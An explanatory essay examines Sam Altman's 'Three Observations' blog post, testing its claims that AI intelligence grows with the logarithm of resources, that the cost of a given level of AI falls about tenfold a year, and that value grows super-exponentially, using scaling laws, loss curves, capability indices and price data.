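# Sam Altman's "Three Observations" and OpenAI's case for continued scaling

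## What Altman claimed, and how the three claims fit together

"Three Observations" is a short essay on the economics of artificial intelligence that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted on his personal blog on 9 February 2025. Altman ran the startup accelerator Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019 and co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, according to Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024). OpenAI later released ChatGPT, and by the time of the post it was trying to restructure as a for-profit company.

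Altman (2025) claims that the intelligence of an AI model grows with the logarithm of the resources put into it, that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that the value of added intelligence grows faster than exponentially. From these three claims, he concludes that investment in AI can keep growing exponentially for some time. The claims take up fewer than two hundred words and are the most compact public statement of why OpenAI thinks it should keep building larger models and data centres.

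### Compute, tokens and logarithms

The models behind ChatGPT are neural networks, mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values. As MacKenzie (2026) describes in *AI's Scale*, a network learns by predicting the next word of a sentence, then adjusting its values according to what the word really was. Doing this across a huge body of text takes an enormous amount of calculation, which the field calls "compute". Training compute is used to build a model, and inference compute is used each time the finished model answers a question or works on a task. Researchers count both in single operations (FLOP), while companies tend to describe their total compute by the electrical power of their data centres, in gigawatts. Models read and write text in chunks called tokens, often shorter than a word, and developers usually charge by the token.

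The base-10 logarithm of a number is how many tens you multiply together to get it. The logarithm of 100 is 2 and that of 1,000 is 3, so multiplying a number by ten adds one to its logarithm. The table applies this to some round sums of money.

| Spending | Base-10 logarithm | Extra spending for this step |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 7 | |
| $100 million | 8 | $90 million |
| $1 billion | 9 | $900 million |
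| $10 billion | 10 | $9 billion |
| $100 billion | 11 | $90 billion |

If a model's intelligence follows the middle column, going from $10 billion to $100 billion brings the same improvement as going from $10 million to $100 million did, at a thousand times the price. These are steeply diminishing returns, and MacKenzie singles out "log" as the word in Altman's post that should give readers pause. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each a perceptible leap over the previous model and each took about 70 times as much training compute.

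### From "The Intelligence Age" to "Three Observations"

Altman had made a looser case for scale a few months earlier in his essay "The Intelligence Age", dated 23 September 2024. (Cyzone's *Sam Altman最新雄文* gives the full English text below a Chinese translation.) The essay attributes AI's recent progress to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, which "got predictably better with scale" while developers put increasing resources into it. Altman predicted that more compute and data would keep making AI better at hard problems, and that researchers would solve the remaining difficulties.

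Altman's most noticed claim was that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might arrive "in a few thousand days". Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*, calculated that 2,000 days is about five and a half years and 5,000 is just under fourteen, which puts the date between 2030 and 2038. Altman added that it could take longer.

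In "The Intelligence Age", Altman also argued for more infrastructure. He wrote that putting AI into many hands requires cheap, abundant compute, which takes a great deal of energy and a great many chips. Without enough infrastructure, he argued, AI would stay scarce, countries would fight wars over it, and it would serve mainly the rich. This is a reason to want more data centres, but Altman did not ask how much improvement a given sum buys or whether that improvement is worth the money. "Three Observations" takes up those questions.

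Its opening observation, the logarithm claim, is that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Altman lists the resources as chiefly training compute, data and inference compute. He adds that one can apparently spend "arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains", and that the scaling laws behind this prediction have held over many orders of magnitude. (A scaling law is a measured regularity linking a model's error to the compute, data and size that went into its training.)

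Altman's second claim is that the cost of using AI of a fixed ability "falls about 10x every 12 months", and that people use far more of it as it gets cheaper. His example is OpenAI's price per token, which dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. He compares this with Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, which he puts at a doubling every 18 months.

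The last claim is about value: "The socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature." This means that each equal step in intelligence multiplies value by a larger factor than the step before, whereas in exponential growth the factor stays the same. Altman bases his conclusion about investment directly on this claim, saying he sees "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future".

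### Why the conclusion rests on the value claim

Taken alone, the logarithm claim is an argument for caution, because each equal gain in intelligence costs a multiple of the one before. The price claim softens this, since what was expensive last year is cheap now, but it does not by itself justify paying for the next gain. A buyer who believed only the price claim might sensibly wait a year and pay a tenth as much. The value claim gives buyers a reason to think the new intelligence is worth its full price today.

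A little algebra shows how much it has to supply. Let *R* be resources and *I* be intelligence, with units chosen so that *I* = log₁₀ *R*. Then *R* = 10^*I*, so each further unit of intelligence requires ten times the resources. Suppose each unit also multiplies the system's value by a factor *g*.

- If *g* stays below ten, value grows more slowly than spending, and sooner or later the next unit costs more than it brings in. This holds even though value is growing exponentially.
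- If *g* is exactly ten, value and spending grow in proportion.
- If *g* is above ten, each round of spending returns proportionally more than the last, and it pays to continue for as long as the money, power and chips hold out.

Super-exponential value means that *g* itself keeps rising. If it rises past ten and stays there, Altman's conclusion follows. But the claim concerns only the shape of the curve, and *g* can keep rising while still below ten. If three successive units of intelligence multiply value by two, then three, then four, growth is super-exponential, yet value has risen 24-fold while spending has risen a thousandfold. An investor could still come out ahead if value had started far above cost, or if *g* were about to climb steeply. But Altman's conclusion about "the near future" depends on the current value of *g*, which he does not give.

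Ord had set out the same reasoning in *The Scaling Paradox* four weeks before the post, but as a hypothesis that would make sense of the industry's behaviour, whereas Altman lists it as an observation. Ord argued that measures of AI quality scale very poorly with resources, but that financial returns might rise so quickly with quality that they "still scale very well as a function of resources". At the high end, he had in mind systems that could replace more than half of all human labour. A developer could keep scaling as long as each model earned enough to pay for training the next, until power, chips or data ran short.

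MacKenzie suggests two reasons to keep spending that do not depend on the value claim. Companies may believe that AI is a winner-takes-all business, where even a slightly better model brings disproportionate rewards, or they may hope that small improvements will suddenly lead to general intelligence. The winner-takes-all motive concerns who captures the value, so it could drive a race between companies even if the total value were growing too slowly to cover what they all spend.

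### What the post leaves out

Altman gives no unit of intelligence. This matters because the logarithm claim and the value claim both depend on the choice of scale. Someone could define a new measure of intelligence that rises tenfold wherever Altman's rises by one. On that measure, intelligence would grow in direct proportion to resources, so the logarithm claim would no longer show diminishing returns, and the value curve would look flatter, though nothing in the world would have changed. Changing the scale does not affect the relationship between resources and value, which is the one an investor cares about, but the post does not estimate it. Altman has continued to speak as though a unit existed. Fortune (2025) quotes him in July 2025 on having cut "the cost of each unit of intelligence" more than tenfold a year for five years.

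Altman also does not say how to measure "socioeconomic value". It could mean economic output, better health, or the revenue of AI companies, and one of these can grow without the others. For example, he writes that AI may turn out to be like the transistor, a discovery that spread into almost every part of the economy and whose gains are so widely distributed that people rarely think about transistor companies. That would be good for society, but less clearly good for whoever is paying for the data centres, since they may not receive much of that value as income.

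Altman supports the logarithm claim with the scaling laws and the price claim with one pair of models, but he gives no evidence or example for the value claim. He repeats all three claims almost word for word in his later written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, but the value claim now begins "We believe that", which seems more accurate.

### Agents, labour and a "compute budget"

Most of the essay is about what happens if the three observations hold. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and Altman loosely defines AGI as a system that can handle increasingly hard problems in many fields about as well as a person could. He adds in a footnote that this definition doesn't change OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, its partner.

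Altman's main illustration, a software engineering agent, is more modest than AGI. This is an AI system that carries out programming tasks by itself. He imagines it eventually doing most of what an engineer with a few years' experience at a top company could do, on tasks lasting up to a couple of days. It needs a lot of supervision, lacks the biggest new ideas, and is surprisingly bad at some things. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025) wrongly presents these limits as a description of AGI itself. Altman's emphasis is on the number of agents. He asks the reader to imagine a thousand such junior colleagues, or a million, and then to imagine them in every field of knowledge work. This is the closest the essay comes to explaining where super-exponential value might come from. However, the example relies on cheap inference to run more copies at one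 level of intelligence, while the claim about value concerns higher levels.

Altman also worries about who gains from AI. He writes that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up" and may need early intervention. He raises the idea of a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI, but thinks that driving the cost of intelligence as low as possible might achieve much of the same effect. The price claim is therefore also his answer to the fear in "The Intelligence Age" that AI could become a tool for the rich. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, reports that he returned to the worry before an audience of infrastructure investors in March 2026 and said that nobody knows what to do about it.

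### A forecast or a case to investors

Some early readers took the post as a prediction about society. The Independent's *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says human-level intelligence is coming* covered AGI, inequality and surveillance but left out the argument about investment. That reading is fair if judged by length, since the great majority of the post is about work, prices, science and the distribution of power.

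Others read the essay as a message to investors. The Decoder's *"Unlimited genius" for all* called it "a soothing pill for investors" and pointed to its timing. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just shaken the stock market with a capable model built with far fewer resources, which made many people wonder whether AI needed such large investments. OpenAI had also just announced Stargate, its data-centre project with partners. SiliconANGLE connected the essay to reports that OpenAI was in talks to raise $40 billion.

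This suspicion was older than the post. When "The Intelligence Age" came out, VentureBeat noted that some readers tied its timing to a funding round then under way. Alberto Romero, in his newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, doubted the sceptics' view that the essay was an investor pitch presented as philosophy, because OpenAI already had more than enough investors. It was reportedly asking for a minimum of $250 million from each, in a round of $5 billion to $7 billion. His objection was a good one in September 2024, but it carries less weight for "Three Observations", because by then the sum under discussion was about six times as large and the plans for data centres were larger still.

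The technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *An AI Call to Arms*, read the earlier essay as an appeal to governments, timed for the United Nations General Assembly, to help with the power and other resources that money alone could not secure. He was less sure about the later one. In *Observations About Sam Altman's Observations*, he found it hard to parse and "a bit all over the place", and thought parts of it read like official OpenAI talking points even though it was a personal blog post. He considered whether Altman had timed it for OpenAI's first television commercial, which ran during the Super Bowl that day, but the commercial struck him as almost the opposite of the post in tone.

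The text partly supports Siegler's sense of it as an official document. It opens with "Our mission" and thanks three OpenAI researchers for reviewing drafts. The sentence on investment also goes beyond a pure forecast, which would need only to predict that spending will rise. Altman argues that there is no reason for it to stop. He later repeated the argument in his Senate testimony, adding that further investment "will lead to further gains, and further benefits to society". In a September 2025 post called "Abundant Intelligence", he described the goal of a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week, and called increasing compute "the literal key to increasing revenue".

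## Does intelligence grow with the logarithm of resources?

Altman's evidence for the logarithm claim is the scaling laws. The best-known early example comes from "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", a 2020 OpenAI paper by Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Dario Amodei and colleagues. It measures how a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen, changes with compute, data and model size.

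### A power law that looks like a logarithm

In the paper, loss (*L*) falls as a power law in compute (*C*), with *L* = *k* × *C*^−0.05, where *k* is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, an 11% cut. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. Toby Ord, in his Forethought essay, gets the same figure from the paper's chart, where loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute grows a millionfold. Data and model size have larger exponents, but halving the loss still takes about 2,000 times the data or 8,000 times the adjustable values.

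With an exponent this small, a power law is hard to distinguish from a logarithm. The table applies the formula to a starting loss of 6.

| Compute, relative to the start | Loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | |
| 10 | 5.35 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 4.77 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 4.25 | 0.52 |
| 10,000 | 3.79 | 0.46 |
| 100,000 | 3.37 | 0.41 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.01 | 0.37 |

If returns were logarithmic, every figure in the last column would be the same. Each is instead 11% smaller than the one before, so the loss falls almost linearly with the logarithm of compute across two or three rows, but returns over the full range are somewhat worse than logarithmic. The match is exact if "intelligence" means the negative logarithm of the loss, because taking logarithms of both sides of the 2020 law gives log *L* = log *k* − 0.05 log *C*. Altman's sentence is therefore a fair paraphrase of that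 law. It slightly overstates the returns in the 2022 "Chinchilla" study, in which, Ord notes, improvement takes more compute than a power law predicts.

OpenAI's charts for o1 come closer than loss to what Altman means by intelligence, because low loss does not guarantee that a model can do something useful. Introduced in September 2024, o1 was OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results on tasks. One chart plots o1's accuracy on a hard mathematics contest for high-school students against training compute, and the other plots it against inference compute. Both have logarithmic horizontal axes, and the points in each lie close to a straight line, so each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of percentage points. Accuracy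 cannot exceed 100%, so neither line can continue for ever, and the charts support logarithmic returns only over the range that OpenAI tested.

### Ord's objection and the reply from algorithms

Ord uses the same charts to argue that AI scales badly, since equal gains in accuracy need exponentially more compute. Computer scientists usually take exponential growth in compute as a sign that a method cannot solve the problem at any useful size. Such growth is typical of brute force, where a program tries every possible answer. Under the 2020 law, compute rises as the 20th power of accuracy (which Ord defines as one divided by the loss), which is technically better than exponential, but the powers computer scientists see in practice are rarely above three. Ord concludes that the scaling laws are "a proof of poor but predictable scaling".

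Altman could accept almost all of Ord's objection, since he already describes the growth as logarithmic. Predictability is also valuable to a company deciding whether to pay for a very large training run. And Ord concedes, as the first section described, that financial returns may scale far better than the technical measures do. His objection therefore doesn't settle whether the investment is worthwhile, but it does show that smooth scaling curves aren't evidence that scaling is cheap.

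Another reply is that developers can make some gains without more compute. Ord cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that training compute grew about fourfold a year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Together these multiply "effective compute" by about 12 a year. The base-10 logarithm of 12 is 1.08, so on Altman's formula intelligence would rise by about one unit a year. A little over half of that rise would come from larger budgets and better chips, and the rest from algorithms.

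Ord anticipates this reply, arguing that better algorithms lower the constant in the equation without changing its shape, so each improvement still requires exponentially more compute than the last. That is correct at any one moment, but a constant that keeps falling threefold a year makes a large difference over several years. A developer that wants ten times the effective compute in a year's time needs only about 3.3 times the actual compute, because better algorithms supply the rest. The actual compute required still grows exponentially, but much more slowly. This slower growth depends on researchers continuing to find better algorithms at the same pace, which the scaling laws do not predict.

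### The loss curves of 2026

For several years the leading developers kept their loss figures secret. Then OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the company's figures, going back to GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other techniques mostly make use of what is already there. Two weeks later Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Both men were discussing whether developers should use loss to set shared limits on AI.

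The measure is pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that it is calculated by averaging the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% for the correct token, and 0.76 to about 47%.

The table below lists these losses alongside a capability index, a single score that Anthropic estimates from a model's results on many tests. The figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article. Each company measured loss on its own data, so OpenAI's losses cannot be compared with Anthropic's.

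| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Claude model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

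The loss of OpenAI's models barely moved for years and then dropped. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, was hardly any better on this measure. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

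OpenAI's chart has dates along the bottom, so nobody outside the company can tell whether this apparent break with a steady law means that loss fell faster than its resources would predict. Raschka says he would still like to see the chart plotted against training compute. A rough calculation suggests that loss may not have fallen faster than predicted. With the exponent from 2020, going from GPT-4o's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would take about 30 times the effective compute. The true exponent for OpenAI's data is probably different, so this figure is only a rough guide, but a company could easily achieve a thirtyfold increase after a long delay. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had such a delay when it failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that it then fixed the problem, applied two years of stored-up research and used the compute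 it had meanwhile acquired.

Ord has suggested instead that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, because OpenAI tested its models on its own computer code and developers have been training recent models more heavily on code. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some support for his doubt. Ivanov measured the loss of 19 models that anyone can download, and the results changed little whether the test text was code, web pages or a mixture of other material.

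### What pretraining loss misses

Kaplan's strongest examples are models whose loss does not track their ability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have the same loss to three decimal places, but 3.7 scores more than ten points higher on the index than 3.5. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points worse. This happens because developers measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning begins, and much of the improvement in those years came from reinforcement learning.

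The 2020 scaling law can support only part of Altman's claim, because it covers the first stage of training, whereas he applies the logarithm to all the resources used to "train and run" a model. The o1 charts suggest that returns at the later stages may also be logarithmic, but with a different slope. If so, the gain from a tenfold increase in spending depends on where the money goes, and "the log of the resources" is shorthand for several relationships.

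In Ivanov's work, a simple formula using only a model's loss and release date accounts for 90% of the variation in the 19 models' index scores. With loss held constant, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (margin of error 35% to 75%) of the rate at which the best open models were improving. About half of recent progress in these models therefore came from something other than better pretraining, though the split may differ for the secretive leading companies.

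The index's trend also has a break that a single logarithmic law would not predict. According to Epoch AI, which created the original version of the index, the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist finds that the two leading companies each sped up by a factor of about two, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. The writer suggests that both breaks came from large-scale reinforcement learning. The new method may have given better returns on the same resources, which would go beyond Ord's picture of algorithms that lower only a constant. Or reinforcement learning may have started from so small a budget that companies could increase it very quickly. The index scores alone cannot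 distinguish between these explanations.

### How much comes from training compute

According to 机器之心, McCandlish, who is now Anthropic's chief architect, said on the day Kaplan's article appeared that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and in many cases far less. He gave no figures for individual models.

Ord puts the training compute of GPT-4, released in early 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A Claude model at McCandlish's limit would have used five times as much. The base-10 logarithm of five is 0.7, so on a literal reading of Altman's formula, with training compute as the only resource, a frontier model of 2026 would be just 0.7 units ahead of GPT-4. By the same calculation, the roughly seventyfold increase in compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4 produced a gain of more than 1.8 units. Such a small gain since GPT-4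 cannot be right, given that Claude Fable 5 scores more than 40 points above GPT-4o, itself a successor to GPT-4.

Algorithmic progress makes up most of the shortfall. Threefold annual improvement over three and a half years multiplies effective compute by about 47, which brings the total increase to more than 200-fold, or about 2.4 units. This fits Kaplan's own account, which says that algorithmic progress has come to dominate the growth in capability and that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP.

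Even so, Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need huge amounts for experiments, generating artificial training data and reinforcement learning. But this is a different argument for data centres from the one in "Three Observations". Altman's "continuous and predictable gains" are those a developer gets by putting more resources into training and running a model. Spending on experiments that may or may not produce a better algorithm is ordinary research spending, which neither the 2020 law nor the o1 charts cover.

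### Inference compute

The best recent support for the logarithm claim comes from the compute that models use while working. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how many tasks AI agents completed with a wide range of token budgets. Success on a set of cybersecurity tasks rose steadily with each tenfold increase in the budget. About 8% of the tasks took agents at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took 50 million. On two sets of software engineering tasks, going from one million tokens to 10 million raised performance by about 25%.

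On HealthBench, a test of healthcare questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. This counts against Altman's suggestion that one can spend "arbitrary amounts of money" and keep gaining, at least for tasks with little or no feedback.

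Where extra compute helps, newer models generally gain more from it than older ones, so the line becomes steeper with each generation. METR has hypothesized that such differences could explain why OpenAI's loss curve broke sharply from its trend in 2026 while the capability indices did not (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

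AISI also measured the length of the tasks that models complete 80% of the time, defined as the time a skilled person would need. For the best models, this rose from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Task length therefore grew about sevenfold with 20 times as many tokens, far more than a logarithm would predict. So for the same kind of cybersecurity task, returns look logarithmic when measured by success rate but much closer to proportional when measured by task length.

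### Does intelligence come in equal steps?

That difference leads to an objection to the whole claim. In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Brock (2026) quotes Altman's phrase "linearly increasing intelligence" and argues that it is meaningful only if equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of intelligence. He draws on the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that the amounts of a quantity must be ordered from less to more and must also be made up of smaller amounts, as a two-metre length is made up of two one-metre lengths. Michell objected that psychologists began assigning numbers to mental abilities without first establishing that those abilities have this structure.

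IQ is Brock's main example. An IQ score gives a person's position relative to the average of a group, so someone who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70. He compares IQ to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by their ability to scratch one another. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

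The classic defence of a single scale comes from Charles Spearman, who found in 1904 that children's scores on different mental tests were correlated, and inferred a common factor. Capability indices make a similar assumption about AI models. They use item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes it as a way to put models and tests on one scale even when no model has taken every test. In a common version, each model has an ability *a* and each test a difficulty *d*, and statisticians choose the values that best fit all the results. The odds of success depend on *a* − *d*, and each additional point of ability multiplies the odds on a given test by the same factor.

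This answers part of Brock's objection. A ten-point gain has a definite meaning anywhere on such an index, unlike on the Mohs scale, and the logarithm claim requires only equal steps. But the steps are equal because the statistician chose that curve. The forum essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ and notes that modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals. An index also has no natural zero, and it does not let us treat one model's intelligence as the sum of two smaller amounts, so it does not meet Michell's standard.

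The choice of scale can determine whether progress looks linear. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's task lengths before comparing them with other measures, because this makes progress roughly linear. That is a reasonable way to compare trends, but a straight line in the results is then partly due to the analyst's choice. Altman's claim is sound as a description of how loss and several test scores respond to compute over the ranges that developers have tried, but no one can test it as a law about intelligence itself, because there is no agreed scale for intelligence.

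## Does the cost of a given level of AI fall tenfold a year?

Altman's price claim is easier to test than his logarithm claim. It holds the level of AI fixed and asks what that level costs, so a score on a single test can stand in for "intelligence" and nobody has to agree on a scale. But people use "the cost of AI" for three different quantities:

- The token price is what a developer charges for a million tokens.
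- The cost of a fixed score is the total bill for reaching a chosen result with whichever model does it most cheaply.
- The cost of the best result is the total bill for matching the highest score that any model has reached so far.

Altman's claim is about the cost of reaching a given level of performance, but his evidence is the price per token. These can change at different rates because some models need more tokens than others for the same task. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a summary of work at Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on a set of university-level mathematics problems, and GPT-5.2 reached the same score in December with 5 million. Even if the price per token had not changed, the cost of that score would have fallen by 88% in eight months.

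A July 2026 METR note on measuring AI agents formally defines the cost of a given level of AI. Let *s*(*x*) be the score an agent reaches when it spends *x* on a task. The cost of a fixed score *s*\* is then *s*⁻¹(*s*\*), the least spending that reaches it. If each new model did what the old one did for a tenth of the money, the cost of every score would fall by the same factor, and one annual rate would describe the decline. METR sees some reason to doubt this, because new models seem to help most at high spending, where they reach scores that an earlier model could hardly have reached at any price. Analysts can measure a decline in the cost of those scores only after a model first achieves them.

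### The 150-fold example

Altman's example runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to mid-2024, about 16 months. A 150-fold fall over that time is 150^(12/16), or about 43-fold a year, over four times the rate he claims. Moore's law, as he states it, comes to 1.6-fold a year.

*Higher Performance, Lower Prices* gives OpenAI's list price for GPT-4 as $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. Epoch AI combines input and output prices into one figure, and its figure for GPT-4 matches an average weighted at three input tokens to each output token.

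| Model | Release | Combined price per million tokens | Times cheaper than GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $7.50 | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | $0.26 | 144 |
| GPT-4o, updated | August 2024 | $4.38 | 8.6 |

GPT-4o, the model Altman names, was five to nine times cheaper than GPT-4, which is a fall of four- to fivefold a year. Only GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, was close to 150 times cheaper.

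GPT-4o mini is a reasonable substitute for GPT-4 on some tasks. In Epoch AI's data it scored 48% on a set of hard mathematics problems where GPT-4 scored 23%, and users preferred its answers in blind comparisons. But it is not on the list of models that matched GPT-4's 86% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash matched that score in February 2025 at $0.18 per million tokens. The price of that score therefore fell about 17-fold a year, so Altman's general claim of tenfold is more cautious than his example and closer to the evidence.

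### Independent estimates

In 2025 Epoch AI tracked the price of matching older models' scores on six tests. For each score, it found the cheapest models that met it over time and fitted an exponential trend to their token prices. Prices fell by between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fell 40-fold a year. The fastest falls had all come in the most recent year, and Epoch AI was unsure that they would last.

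The 40-fold figure is also high partly because it comes from a fitted line, which falls from $53 to $0.08. The actual prices were $37.50 for GPT-4 and $0.12 for Phi 4, the cheapest model to match it by December 2024. At those prices, the cost fell about 27-fold a year.

This method compares token prices, which makes reasoning models look cheaper than they are because they use far more tokens. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, corrected for this by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price any provider charged for them. Their prices cover April 2024 to November 2025. They left out models that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, then estimated how fast the cost of a given score fell. The last three columns of the table, calculated from their results, split the yearly fall into factors that multiply together.

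| Test | Yearly fall in cost | 90% interval | Algorithms | Hardware | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | | | |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a five- to tenfold fall each year, so Altman's figure is at the top of their range. After three years, a tenfold yearly fall makes a given score 1,000 times cheaper, compared with 125 times for a fivefold fall. The software result is based on only 13 data points and is compatible with no fall at all.

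The rate also varies with the score, so no single rate applies to every level of AI. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of scoring in the highest band fell 31-fold a year, but the cost of scoring in the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. Costs that are already low may have little further to fall.

Token prices on their own have fallen much more slowly. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that they halve every 1.10 years for economy models (a 1.9-fold fall per year) and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models (1.6-fold). The mid-tier rate is almost the same as the Moore's law rate Altman cites. These slower declines are consistent with the faster ones above, because one year's economy model can often do what required a more expensive model the year before.

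### Where the savings come from

To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models that anyone can download and run. Many companies compete to host these models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them. Cheaper hardware cut costs by about 30% a year. After allowing for that, prices still fell threefold a year, which the researchers attribute to better algorithms. They treat the faster fall in other models' prices as a sign of shrinking profit margins.

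"Algorithms" here covers several techniques. One, which the venture capital firm a16z cited in 2024, is training models on far more text than researchers once thought optimal, which lets a smaller model match a larger one. Another is the mixture-of-experts design, which runs only part of the network for each token. A third is distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's answers.

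Savings from lower profit margins are less durable, because a company that already sells at cost has no profit left to cut. Without the competition factor, the price of a given level of performance on the mathematics test would have fallen 4.7-fold instead of 11.7-fold.

In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", Altman predicted that in the long run the cost of intelligence would approach the cost of electricity as data centre production became automated. He put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a million queries would need $34 of electricity. A million 500-token answers from GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheap models of 2026, would cost $600. The comparison is loose, since the energy figure is older and covers a different mix of queries. But the price is about 18 times the electricity cost, so tenfold annual falls could continue for little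 more than a year unless the energy needed per answer also kept falling. Cheaper hardware has so far contributed much less to the fall in cost than better algorithms, which can also reduce energy use.

### OpenAI's price cuts of July 2026

Luna reached that price through an unusually large cut. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), finance chief Sarah Friar reported that Luna's price had fallen 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. The price of the stronger GPT-5.6 Terra fell 20%, to $2 and $12. Developers have usually lowered prices by releasing a new model, and Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data where a proprietary model's own price changed.

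These are falls at a fixed level of AI, but one was fivefold and the other 1.25-fold, so they do not establish a yearly rate. Competition probably played a part. The Wall Street Journal had reported in June that OpenAI was considering large price cuts to win business customers from Anthropic, according to 许, in *补贴→Token计费→降价！OpenAI打响价格战，Token经济学拐点将至？*. Friar writes that GPT-5.6 Sol, another model in the series, had helped engineers cut the cost of serving models by 20% and generate tokens over 15% more efficiently. Those gains alone would not cover an 80% price cut, so the rest must have come from other efficiencies or from OpenAI's margin.

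Friar argues that the right measure is the cost of a successful outcome, including retries, human oversight and errors. On the public tasks of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, OpenAI raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% while using a sixth of the output tokens. It did this by changing how the surrounding software kept track of earlier work. The model and its price stayed the same, so a comparison of token prices would not show the saving.

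### Why bills rise while prices fall

Many customers want the best result available, and its cost has been rising. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of matching the record score on their three tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. In their example, inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next small improvement needs 100 times as much of it, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the apparent progress coincided with higher spending on each run of the test.

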